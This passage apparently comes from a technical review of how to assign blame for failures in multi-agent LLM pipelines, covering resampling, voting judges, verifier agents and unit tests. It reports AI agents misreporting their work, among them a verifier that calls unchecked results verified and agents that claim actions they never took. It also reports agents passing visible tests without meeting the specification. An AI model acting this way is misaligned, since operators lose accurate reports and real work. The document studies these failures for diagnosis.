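*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) came closer to resampling a single stage by keeping the transcript of an airline conversation fixed and resampling only the agent's next action. The scores predicted failure with an AUROC of at most 0.588. Neither study tested whether the step with the least agreement was the one that caused the failure. Agreement might still help identify that step in a run already known to have failed, but this would need to be checked against attribution labels.

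Bouchard and Chauhan also compared ways of predicting whether a run succeeded that need different amounts of computation. Running the agent three more times and comparing its actions gave an average AUROC of 0.705, while asking it once to assess its own run gave 0.691. Both averages use the best measure for each combination of model and benchmark, so an operator who has to choose a measure in advance should expect lower scores.

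Reruns can be misleading when most of them fail. GPT-4o mini succeeded on 11 percent of the telecom tasks, and a measure of whether its runs reached equivalent outcomes had an AUROC of 0.34. Most comparisons were between two failed runs, so agreement was often a sign of failure.

### When several answers are right

Refund amounts are easy to group, but plans are hard because different calculations can give the same result. One sampled plan might take 20 percent off the price of a mug and multiply by three, while another takes three eighths of the amount the customer paid. Both give a refund of $24. If the grouping treats them as different answers, agreement among the planner's samples drops and the planner gets blamed for an error that doesn't exist.

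In Mehta's tests with Llama, the 21 comparison questions got less consistent answers than the other 79 (62 versus 77 percent agreement), but the answers were correct slightly more often (80 versus 76 percent). Matching text too strictly also makes agreement a less reliable sign of correctness. Mehta's scoring counted "Pasek and Paul" as wrong because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul", and a program that groups matching answers could treat these as two different answers.

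*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compares runs at separate levels, including the sequence of tools an agent calls and the arguments it passes to them. Two executors may both look up the order and then call a refund calculator, but get different refunds because one enters the three mugs the customer returned and the other enters the five the customer kept. A program that compares only tool sequences would miss this difference, but would count an extra, harmless look at the refund policy as disagreement.

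Grouping runs by outcome avoids some of this. Bouchard and Chauhan had a language model read two complete runs and decide whether they reached the same result. They checked 1,365 of these decisions against the final state of a database. When the model called two runs equivalent, it was right 88 percent of the time, and it found 93 percent of the equivalent pairs. Comparing only the agents' closing messages predicted success less well, partly because an agent may report an action there that it never took.

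To compare a planner's samples, the operator can give each plan to the same executor and group the plans by the refunds that result. This adds an executor call per sample, and the executor's mistakes then count against the plans. Long reports are even harder to compare because no two samples will match as a whole. Some methods compare individual claims instead, but one report may omit a claim that another includes without either being wrong.

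### Voting on who is to blame

An operator can ask several judges which agent caused the failure and take a vote, instead of repeating the task. This also works for stages whose outputs can't be compared, such as a planner that writes instructions.

*Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025) introduced a method of this kind called ECHO. It gives a condensed version of the failed run to three analysts, which are the same model with different instructions, such as to demand strong evidence or question the obvious explanation. Each analyst names the agent and step it blames and states its confidence. ECHO discards verdicts with confidence below 0.3 and weights the rest by confidence.

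On Who&When, ECHO named the right agent in about 68 percent of runs and the right step in 27 to 29 percent. Withholding the reference answer lowered these figures by at most 1.6 points. The voting's contribution is unclear because Banerjee and colleagues replaced a single judge with several analysts and introduced the vote at the same time. On the hand-crafted runs, six analysts named the right agent slightly less often than three (66.7 against 68.4 percent) and used about 60 percent more tokens. Analysts based on one model probably share many mistakes. Weighting votes by confidence may not help either. Althoubi tested weighted votes on ordinary questions in 280 combinations of method, benchmark and model, and none was significantly better than a plain majority.

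*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) has the agents that did the work assign the blame. Each agent reviews its own part of the session, notes anything suspicious about the others, and privately votes for one or more culprits or for none. The paper compares these independent votes with votes cast after the agents read each other's reviews, and with the verdict of a single model that reads the whole session. It tests the methods on Who&When and on two systems with planted faults, one for planning rehabilitation and one for trading shares. Neither the voting agents nor the single judge sees the expected output. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method found exactly the right culprits.

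| System | Model | Single judge | Independent votes | Votes after sharing reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30.6 | 55.4 | 57.9 |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 120B | 40.5 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 20B | 36.4 | 49.6 | 46.3 |
| Rehabilitation | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.3 | 63.3 | 58.0 |
| Rehabilitation | GPT-OSS 120B | 32.0 | 46.7 | 44.7 |
| Rehabilitation | GPT-OSS 20B | 12.7 | 30.7 | 32.0 |
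| Trading | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9 | 85.3 | 36.3 |
| Trading | GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3 | 83.3 | 34.3 |
| Trading | GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2 | 66.7 | 53.9 |

Sharing the reviews did the most damage in the trading system. Its data feed included financial results dated after the simulated day. This was harmless, but many reviews mentioned the analyst who had reported these results. After reading the reviews, agents often kept their own suspect and added this analyst to their vote, which gave the analyst at least as many votes as the real culprit. Letting the agents question each other afterwards recovered only part of the loss for two of the models and none for the third. An operator who wants a vote on blame should therefore collect the verdicts before any judge sees another's.

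The comparison with the single judge favors POIROT's tally, which was given the number of culprits in each case and kept only that many of the top candidates. The single judge had to work out the number itself. It also scored close to chance on the Who&When cases, where picking one of the two to four agents at random would be right about 36 percent of the time, so beating it proves little. Independent voting still did 12 to 20 points better than a random choice, but in a live system the number of faulty stages is unknown. Independent voting also used 5 to 23 times as many tokens as the single judge on the rehabilitation and trading systems.

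FLKR uses the word "consistency" in another sense. Geng, Gu and colleagues, in *Failure Localization in Multi-Agent Code Generation via Knowledge-Guided and Transferable Reasoning*, designed it for teams of agents that write programs. It takes no repeated samples. Instead, it turns each agent's contribution into a vector *z*ᵢ and measures how far that contribution departs from known solution strategies and from the work of neighboring agents:

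*d*ᵢ = λ₁(1 − maxⱼ αᵢⱼ) + λ₂‖*z*ᵢ − *z̄*ᵢ‖.

Here αᵢⱼ measures how well agent *i*'s work matches strategy *j* relative to the other strategies retrieved for the problem. *z̄*ᵢ is the average vector of the neighboring agents, and the two λs are weights. A small neural network combines *d*ᵢ with *z*ᵢ to estimate each agent's share of responsibility. Training used 2,520 failures without attribution labels.

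On 142 failures labeled by experts, FLKR's top suspect was the right agent 78 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the best prompted language model. In the 84 cases where the agents had followed a valid but unusual strategy, the figures were 62 and 25 percent. FLKR's input includes a description of the expected output, and its strategies come from a curated collection with hand-labeled templates. An operator would have to build such a collection for each kind of work, and much of that work has no standard solutions. Comparing an agent with its neighbors is also risky when the only stage that differs is right, as in run D.

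## Verifier agents as a substitute label

A majority vote blames the wrong stage in run D. A verifier agent can avoid this mistake by reading the order and the refund policy and working out that $24 is correct, even if the other stages disagree. It can also judge outputs that are hard to compare, such as a planner's written instructions.

Anyone who sets up a verifier has to decide what evidence to give it and which model to run it on. They also have to decide whether it judges single steps, handoffs between stages or whole runs, and how to use its verdict to assign blame to a particular stage.

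### What evidence the verifier gets

Suppose the executor reports that it refunded $24. A verifier that reads only this message can check the arithmetic. If it also has the trace, it can check whether the executor looked up the order and called the refund tool. But only the payment database shows whether the customer got $24, $30 or nothing.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compares its own verifier, Sauron, with four others that differ in the evidence they can access. The test used 100 runs of a personal assistant and 2,586 criteria. One criterion, for example, required the total in a saved spending report to match the account data the agent retrieved. People had judged each criterion as met or unmet, and about 30 percent were unmet. The F1 score in the table is high only if a verifier finds most of the unmet criteria and raises few false alarms.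 All five verifiers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Verifier | Final state | Trace | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | yes | yes | 0.96 |
| Gandalf | yes | no | 0.92 |
| Archipelago | changes only | no | 0.92 |
| Autorubric | no | no | 0.65 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | yes | yes | 0.52 |

The verifier that read only the agent's reply did much worse than three of the four that could inspect the state. But access to evidence is not enough, since Agent-as-a-Judge could inspect both the state and the trace and still came last. It follows a fixed sequence of steps designed for programming tasks.

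Sauron's investigator searches the state and the trace with small queries and proposes claims, each with the location of its evidence. A separate check fetches the evidence and rejects any claim that the evidence doesn't support, and a verdict counts only if it rests on claims that passed. In one example, the investigator finds a total of $1,147 in the saved report but $1,832.48 in the data the agent had retrieved. In a smaller test that included many planted faults, switching off the claim checks lowered F1 by 0.03, while removing access to the trace lowered it by 0.15.

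Sanayei and colleagues also made 637 pairs of runs, each with one faulty and one clean version. A verifier's score is the share of faulty versions it judges correctly minus the share of clean versions it misjudges. In the results below, Gandalf and Autorubric received the full trace.

| Verifier | All 13 kinds of fault | Agent's claim doesn't match the state | Reported change never reached the state |
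|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Autorubric with trace | 0.71 | −0.94 | −0.20 |
| Gandalf with trace | 0.67 | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Archipelago | 0.08 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Autorubric can't inspect the state, so it can't tell the two versions of a mismatch apart, and giving both the same verdict would score zero. Its score of −0.94 most likely means that it abstained, which the scoring counts as an error on both versions. For an operator, an abstention is better than a false pass, so the score probably looks worse than it is. Gandalf's result is more worrying because Gandalf could inspect both the state and the trace and still missed the contradictions. The judge in SILENT-Bench, which did no better than chance, had access to the conversation but not the database.

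Without the trace, Autorubric's overall score was −0.17. It judged faulty runs by the agent's own account of its work, which is the evidence most likely to be wrong when a stage is faulty.

These results depend on some ground truth. People wrote the criteria for each run, and some contain the right answer. One requires the agent's report to give May 22, 2026 as the next billing date. An operator without reference answers can't write that kind of criterion, but can still require that the refund in the database match the one in the reply, or that the executor read the order before calculating. Sauron did at least as well on criteria about the agent's process (0.97) as on criteria about outcomes (0.96).

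The wording of the criteria also affects the verdicts. Sauron's verdicts differed from the human judgments on 65 criteria, and all but three of these differences came from how the criterion was read. For example, it failed the report with the billing date because the text said "May 22" without the year. A check like this costs about $3 per run for 26 criteria, which is affordable for expensive tasks but perhaps not for every small refund.

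### When checking is easier than solving

The main argument for verifiers is that checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. A completed Sudoku is an obvious example. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 open-weight models on nine benchmarks. They measured the verifier gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

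If an executor is right 60 percent of the time and 75 percent of the answers that pass the verifier are right, the gain from verification is 15 percentage points. Gains were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for general knowledge and specialized science questions, where a model that lacks the relevant fact can't use it to check an answer.

Checking a refund is closer to the second group. To decide whether $24 is right, the verifier has to find the discount, count the returned mugs and multiply, which is what the executor did. It gains an advantage only if it has other evidence or a narrower job. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists advantages a verifier can have even if it runs on the same model as the worker. It can compare conflicting answers from several attempts, concentrate on one claim, look up evidence that the worker skipped, and follow a checklist drawn from past failures.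 In run F, the executor refunded the mugs the customer kept. A verifier asked only which field of the order held the number of returned mugs may well be more likely to find that error than one asked whether $40 "looks right".

A verifier can have a high gain and still be unsuitable for assigning blame. Suppose the executor gets 60 of 100 answers right and a strict verifier accepts 20, of which 19 are right. The gain is 35 points, but the verifier has also rejected 41 of the 60 right answers, a false alarm rate of 68 percent. This may be acceptable to someone who can resample until an answer passes, but the blame records would charge the executor with 80 errors when it made 40.

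### Shared blind spots

Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when a model checked its own answers. Gains were somewhat larger when it checked another model of the same family and largest when it checked a model from a different family. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled those of the model they were checking. Stronger models were better at checking other families' work but no better at improving their own.

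Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models gain less from a separate check because they already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in 1 to 2 percent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. All of these models are now old, and none had more than 72 billion parameters, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

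Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, examined the problem more directly, with six small vision models answering questions about medical images. Each model judged its own answers in a new conversation and accepted 71.0 percent of the wrong ones on average (a sensitivity of 29 percent). They then gave each verifier wrong answers from all six models without naming the source. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that every verifier favored its own errors, with odds of accepting them 2.32 to 8.53 times as high as for other models' errors.

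If a verifier accepts half of the errors made by other models, these ratios mean that it accepts about 70 to 90 percent of comparable errors made by its own model. In a pipeline that mixes models, it would flag 50 percent of the errors from a stage that uses another model but only about 10 to 30 percent from a stage that uses its own. If both stages had the same error rate, the first would appear to make 1.7 to 5 times as many errors as the second.

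When the verifier solved the problem again without seeing the worker's answer, it produced the same error or a compatible one in 79.0 percent of cases with a known wrong answer. Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check, used when the new attempt disagrees with the original answer. The model describes the smallest visible difference between the two, a fresh instance looks for that feature without seeing either answer, and the observation decides whether the original answer stands. For the mug refund, rival answers of $24 and $30 would lead to a question about which discount the order record shows.

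In a first test, this narrower check withdrew 23.9 percent of the false acceptances and 12.1 percent of the correct ones, so it removes more wrong answers than right ones only if more than about a third of the accepted answers are wrong. It can't help when the second attempt repeats the first answer, because there is no difference to examine. Medical images are a hard case. Five of the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 points less often on general image questions.

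Retrying until the verifier approves doesn't solve the problem either. After a model spent five rounds revising its answers using its own verdicts, 66.9 to 96.0 percent of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong but approved by the verifier. At most 5.9 percent had been corrected.

Models also favor their own output when they rank answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own model's medical answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Even judges whose own answers were among the worst did this. Explicitly knowing which model wrote an answer didn't explain the bias, so hiding the models' names is unlikely to remove it. A judge may also prefer its own model's answers because they are better, so measurements of bias need to account for quality. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that does this with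 tasks whose answers can be checked, and other work in which judges favored models that behave like them.

This evidence supports choosing a verifier from another model family, although mixing families brought little benefit in Gorbett and colleagues' tests. An operator who can label a small sample should count how many of each stage's actual errors a candidate verifier catches. Without such a sample, a verifier from a different developer is a reasonable starting point.

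### Getting from a verdict to a stage

When a verifier judges every step, the operator can blame the first step it flags. This rule is unreliable on long traces, because the verifier may flag a correct step before it reaches the real error.

*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts with the whole run instead. For each of 14 kinds of error, it gives the model a statement, for example that an agent departed from the task requirements. The model decides whether the trace supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. It then chooses the responsible agent only for supported errors.

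On the Aegis benchmark, this raised GPT-4.1's F1 score for naming the kinds of error from 20.7 to 28.0 out of 100, and its score for naming faulty agents from 37.5 to 49.5. But its score for matching the right agent with the right error rose only from 7.4 to 7.6. No model scored above 8 on this combined measure without extra training, and the best trained version reached 12.2. On Who&When, the method lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's agent score from 55.6 to 43.3. These models are old too, but confirming that something went wrong is evidently a different skill from identifying which agent caused it.

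*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) narrows down the steps before a judge sees them. It starts from the final result and works backward through handoffs between agents and through numbers, identifiers and quotations that recur in the trace. The judge gets detailed records of the linked steps and a short overview of the rest, and chooses a culprit in a single call.

Without the reference answer, CoLFA found the right step in 21.8 percent of 1,140 failed LongRCA runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 23.6 percent with GLM-5.3-Flash. The runs averaged 156 steps, and CoLFA used about 22,000 tokens per run, compared with about 53,000 for reading the whole trace. On Who&When it reached 44.6 and 46.7 percent, but the judge had the reference answer there, so an operator without one shouldn't expect those figures.

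Much of the improvement came from the judge's instructions. With DeepSeek on LongRCA, a standard prompt and the whole trace gave 1.4 percent. Luo and colleagues' own prompt raised this to 17.9 percent, still with the whole trace, and selecting and organizing the steps added another 3.9 points. However, the judge can't blame a step that CoLFA left out.

### BLADE, step by step

*BLADE* also follows the handoffs but keeps every step as a possible cause of the failure. It works in three stages and uses Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question.

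BLADE first uses Jev to estimate which earlier step, if any, each step depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs. It keeps links with a probability of at least 0.3.

Next, it audits how steps used their sources, checking at most two per step. Jev chooses among nine labels. Some mean that the step used its source properly or that there is too little evidence to tell. Others mean the step introduced an error, for example by misreading the source or adopting an unverified claim. The rest mean it passed on an existing error or repaired one.

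Finally, Jev reads the whole trace together with these findings and gives each step a probability of being the decisive error. BLADE blames the most probable one:

*t̂* = arg maxₜ *P*(step *t* | task, trace, findings).

The findings are only evidence, and this last judgment can overrule them, because a step may have misread its source without affecting the result, or the audit may have missed a decisive mistake.

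In run D, a correct audit would find that the executor repaired the planner's $30 and that the critic then introduced a new error. In run A, it would find that the executor and the critic passed on an error that originated with the planner. The labels closely match Barrak's flags for repair and harm, but they come from a model's reading of each handoff rather than from a comparison with $24. If Jev also overlooked the discount, it would record the executor's repair in run D as an error.

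BLADE was tested on 1,228 failed runs and was not given the reference answer. The table compares it with direct judging, in which Jev reads the whole trace and answers the same final question without the audit.

| Collection | Failures | Right step, direct judging | Right step, BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-crafted | natural | 24.1% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | natural | 50.0% | 54.0% |
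| *Who&When Pro*, Magentic-One | injected | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| *Who&When Pro*, DyLAN | injected | 52.6% | 56.6% |
| *Who&When Pro*, MetaGPT | injected | 54.3% | 65.4% |
| Average of the five | | 52.0% | 57.6% |

The average gives each collection the same weight, although 811 of the runs come from Magentic-One's injected failures. If every run counts equally, accuracy rises from about 68 to about 72 percent. On the hand-crafted runs, BLADE was right in only four more cases than direct judging, and binary search did equally well.

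The gap between natural and injected failures is largest for Magentic-One, where BLADE found 31.0 percent of the natural errors and 80.9 percent of the injected ones. Length explains part of the gap. Accuracy was 56.1 percent on injected runs with more than seven agent steps, and the natural runs are much longer than that. The gap isn't universal, since natural failures in the algorithm-generated runs were about as easy to locate as DyLAN's injected ones.

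The audit findings were also much less informative on natural failures. When the audit found that a decision had introduced an error, that decision was the decisive one in 59.5 percent of cases on the injected Magentic-One runs, but in only 11.9 percent on the natural failures in Who&When. An operator who blamed every decision flagged this way would be wrong about seven times in eight on Who&When, even knowing that the run had failed.

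The audit still helped. Dependency information alone gave mixed results, but adding the audit's findings raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on each of the four collections tested. Auditing every pair of steps required four to eight times as many checks and was no better on three of the four. The whole experiment cost about $1.90 in model fees, so the method is cheap to try. It is unknown whether it works as well with a model other than Jev.

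### Evidence that no agent used

Auditing handoffs makes sense because the evidence against an error is often already in the trace. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. In 68 runs (72 percent), something in the trace contradicted the error before the run ended. In 88 percent of those 68 runs, no agent acted on this evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

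A language model, Claude, annotated the runs, and no person checked a sample of its annotations. In 59 percent of the Who&When runs, Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of the human label. The two labels mark slightly different things, so some disagreement is expected. The sample also contains only failures, so it leaves out any run that succeeded because an agent noticed the contradiction and corrected the error. The 88 percent therefore doesn't measure how often agents ignore such evidence in general.

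Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74 percent of the runs. Nobody reran the pipelines with such a judge, and Gandalf's results suggest that a verifier may not use evidence even when it is available. Catching the error also might not have been enough for the run to succeed. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the faulty information. Typically, the orchestrator detected that the agents were looping and changed the next action, but kept the faulty information that had caused the loop.

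A text search of all the Who&When traces found that 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs (45 percent) ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then published a final answer that no agent had produced. The benchmark labels an agent other than the orchestrator as at fault in 21 of those 25 runs.

The blamed agents may have made real mistakes earlier, but the crash left them no chance to recover. This also makes scores on the hand-crafted runs harder to interpret, including BLADE's 31.0 percent. A verifier that has to choose from a list of agents will blame one of them even when the software failed. Operators should therefore list the surrounding software as a possible answer and give the verifier the software's error messages.

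### When the verifier is a stage

Barrak's critic is a verifier, so an error that reaches the customer has usually passed a check. In run A, the planner, the critic or both can be blamed, depending on the attribution rule.

The choice of rule can greatly change the statistics. In the 95 runs, Claude applied the label "incorrect verification" to 44 but traced the error's origin to verification in only nine. A team would conclude that verification is its main problem if it counted missed errors as the verifier's failures, but not if it counted only the errors that began there.

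The 44 runs also had very different origins:

| Where the error came from | Runs | What the check would have needed to examine |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong decision | 16 | Whether the decision follows from the evidence |
| A fabricated fact or result | 16 | The source of the claim |
| A corrupted handoff | 6 | The user's original request |
| A misread observation | 4 | The original observation |
| A defective brief | 2 | Whether the task as given makes sense |

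Blaming "the verifier" for every missed error wouldn't tell a developer what to fix. Suppose the planner passes on the wrong order number. A verifier that recalculates the refund from the executor's notes will approve a refund that is correct for the wrong order. To catch the mistake, the verifier needs the customer's message, and a stronger model won't help without it.

It is therefore better to record both the stage where each failure began and any later check that had the evidence and the duty to catch it. The reviewer who approved the false Boeing figures had no source documents, so the second entry would be blank. If the critic in run A had the order record, the second entry would name the critic.

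The critic's own verdict cannot serve as the substitute label, because the published answer would match it by definition. Every run would then count as a success, and the critic could never be blamed.

A separate verifier that runs on the critic's model has a milder form of this problem, because it will tend to accept the critic's mistakes. A different model with access to the payment database would be better. If the operator lets this verifier block refunds or send them back for another attempt, it also becomes a stage, and the blame records need to cover its mistakes.

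## Unit tests and other executable checks

A unit test normally returns the same result every time and takes almost no compute to repeat, whereas a verifier agent may judge the same refund differently on another attempt.

Suppose the shop rebuilds its pipeline around code. The planner writes out the refund rule, the executor turns it into a small program, and the critic revises the program. A unit test then runs the finished program on a half-price order. If the test fails, any of the three stages could have caused it. The operator can narrow this down by saving the executor's version and running the same test on it.

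| Executor's program | Critic's program | What the two results show |
|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | The critic broke the program |
| fails | passes | The critic repaired it |
| fails | fails | The program was already faulty when the critic received it |
| passes | passes | There is no fault that this test can detect |

These results correspond to Barrak's flags for harm and repair, and the operator gets them without knowing the right answer for the current customer. When both programs fail, either the planner or the executor could still be at fault, because the operator can't run a written plan to test it. A simple check of the plan, such as whether it mentions the discount, will settle some of these cases.

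Other tests check a property that every correct refund has. A customer who returns everything should get back what they paid. For the eight mugs that is $64, and a program that ignores the discount would refund $80. The test exposes this fault even though nobody has worked out the refund for three mugs. It would miss a program that spreads the payment evenly over items with different prices, because the total would still be correct.

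A passing test result applies only to the version tested. If the critic edits the program after the last test, the customer gets an untested version. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, therefore separates whether a check ran properly on the intended version from whether its judgment is sound. An agent's claim that it has finished is no substitute for either. In one set of trials Jarmak describes, a model submitted work every time, but an outside check accepted only 44 percent of the submissions.

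### Tests that accept wrong code

Much of the evidence on existing tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from the history of open-source Python projects. An agent has to change the code so that certain failing tests pass and the tests of unrelated functions still pass. The projects' developers wrote these tests for their own use, so they resemble the tests a company would already have.

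In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 agent-written changes that had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78 percent). In one task, the code had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 changes without the conversion passed.

These counts allow a rough estimate of the original tests' sensitivity. The changes came from 30 agents that each attempted 500 tasks, so the original tests had rejected 3,959 of 15,000 attempts. If all the rejected attempts were wrong and the stronger tests found exactly the remaining wrong ones, the original tests caught 3,959 of 6,143 wrong attempts, or 64 percent. The true figure is lower if the original tests rejected some correct code or both sets of tests missed some wrong code.

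The tests missed more errors from some agents than from others. The first-place agent's score fell from 78.80 to 62.20 percent, which moved it to fifth. An operator who chose an executor by its score on the original tests would have picked one that passed those tests more often than it fixed the code.

To strengthen a test suite, Yu and colleagues first had a language model write tests for the lines that a fix affects. They then had it write plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, and add tests to reject them. A test can run a faulty line without checking what the line produces, and covering more lines raised the number of tasks with a newly rejected change only from 190 to 198. Adding tests that reject the wrong fixes raised it to 251.

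The method needs a correct fix to start from, which an operator doesn't have for new code. But the operator can do something similar with an older program that has proved reliable, for example by deleting the discount from it and seeing whether any test fails.

The operator's choice of tests also matters. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that agents' scores were noticeably too high when researchers ran only the test files that the original developers had modified for the fix. More than a third of the changes that were certainly wrong contained faulty edits beyond what the fix required. In a pipeline, a critic that tries to improve unrelated code could introduce similar faults, and tests limited to the refund calculation wouldn't detect them.

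A stricter standard is whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they also rejected 32 percent of the human-written changes that their projects had adopted. It overstates how often the tests missed an error, because it includes changes rejected for poor style as well as wrong code. The agents also date from 2024 and 2025.

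### Tests that reject right code

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified for the opposite fault. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
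|---|---|
| The tests require details that a correct solution need not have | 35.5% |
| The tests check for functions that the task description never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, whose name was not in the description. Correct solutions that used another name failed at the import, before their behavior was tested. In another task, the original developers had fixed three problems at once, and the tests covered all three even though the description covered only one.

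The 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI selected tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16 percent of all 500, and the unaudited tasks may contain more. METR's maintainers also looked at 31 changes that the tests had rejected, and found a wrongly rejected change in only one of 27 tasks. The two findings are compatible because a test can be capable of rejecting correct code even if most of the code it actually rejects is wrong.

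OpenAI selected its sample much as an operator chooses what to investigate. Operators investigate failures, especially recurring ones, and faulty tests are much more common among these than in the test suite as a whole. When every available model fails the same test, the operator should inspect the test before replacing a pipeline stage.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Human reviewers named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4 percent of tasks, while the AI investigators did so in 4.1 percent.

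Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated both kinds of error from attempts at 30 tasks from each benchmark. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the SWE-Bench Pro tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5 percent of the time and rejected right ones 24 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 and 1.1 percent for DeepSWE. Datacurve had an interest in this result, and a language model decided which solutions were right. The difference is still plausible, because Epoch AI, a research group, describes DeepSWE's tests as hand-written checks of what the program does, not how it is implemented.

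If a pipeline's tests had the error rates that Datacurve found for SWE-Bench Pro, and its executor was wrong 10 percent of the time, the tests would flag about 31 percent of the executor's programs, and 70 percent of those flags would be false. Overly strict tests can also shift blame between stages. If a test calls the refund function by the name the executor gave it, and the critic renames the function throughout the program, the test fails and the critic appears in the records to have broken a program that still works.

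### Tests that agents write

Companies often have no tests for the code their agents produce, but coding agents readily write their own. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 3,000 runs of six models on SWE-bench Verified. They found that the agents' own tests failed about as often when the agent solved the task as when it didn't. Commands that ran the test files ended in an error 19.75 percent of the time on solved tasks and 21.32 percent on unsolved ones. For three of the five models that regularly wrote tests, errors were slightly more common on solved tasks.

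The counts cover the whole run, including tests of unfinished code and errors in the test environment. The last test before submission may be more informative, but Chen and colleagues didn't report it separately. An operator who counts failed commands in the trace will learn almost nothing about the outcome.

Many of the files mainly printed values instead of testing them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements per solved task that printed a value and only five that checked one. A printed value helps the agent see what its program does, but it doesn't produce a pass or a failure. More than half of the checks required an exact value, which the agent usually has to work out for itself. If an executor overlooks the discount, it will write a program that refunds $30 and a test that expects $30, so the test will pass despite the error.

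Asking for more tests didn't help either. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to write new test files, it solved 359 of the 500 tasks, the same number as before. It solved 27 tasks that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved.

The order matters when the same model writes both the code and the tests. Konstantinou (2026) found in *On the risk of coding before testing* that models copy faults from existing code into the tests they write for it. Tests written after faulty code had a fault detection rate of 14 percent, significantly lower than tests written independently. An agent that hasn't seen the executor's program should therefore write the pipeline's tests from the customer's request and the refund policy.

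Model-written tests can also be faulty themselves. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), only 56 to 59 percent of the generated tests passed. Sometimes the model responded to an error by writing a replacement for part of the program, so the test no longer checked the original code.

A mock is a stand-in for part of a program that returns a prepared response. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents are more likely to add mocks and warns that the resulting tests may check real interactions less well. If a mock payment service always confirms the payment, the test passes even when the executor sends the amount in a form that the real service would reject. This is a serious gap for blame assignment because the faults that mocks hide are often in handoffs.

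*DevOps-Gym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build and maintain software, requires that at least one of the agent's generated tests fail on the faulty program and pass on the repaired one, and that none fail on the repaired one. An operator can apply this criterion to any fault that the team has already fixed, since both versions of the program exist.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

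Agents sometimes satisfy the tests without doing what the user wanted. *SpecBench* (2026) measured this by giving agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering a single feature. It withheld other tests that combine the same features as a real user would. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden test scores was larger for smaller models and grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code.

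*SpecBench* treats the whole gap as a sign that agents aim at the tests instead of the specification. Some of it may come from honest mistakes, because features are harder to combine than to build separately. In either case, visible tests make a stage look better than it is. If the executor can read the tests and the planner can't, the blame records will undercount the executor's errors. The operator can limit this bias by hiding some tests from every stage and using only those to assign blame.

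### Separating agent failures from defective tasks

A test can fail for reasons outside the agents, and an operator should rule these out before blaming a stage. *Verifying the Verifiers*, by Hu, Shukla and Huang, presents AutoTriage, a system that gives a language model the record of a failed coding run and a sandbox where it can run the code, repeat the tests and read the error logs. The model then classifies the failure as the agent's or as the result of a defective task, such as one with ambiguous instructions, unreliable tests or a broken environment.

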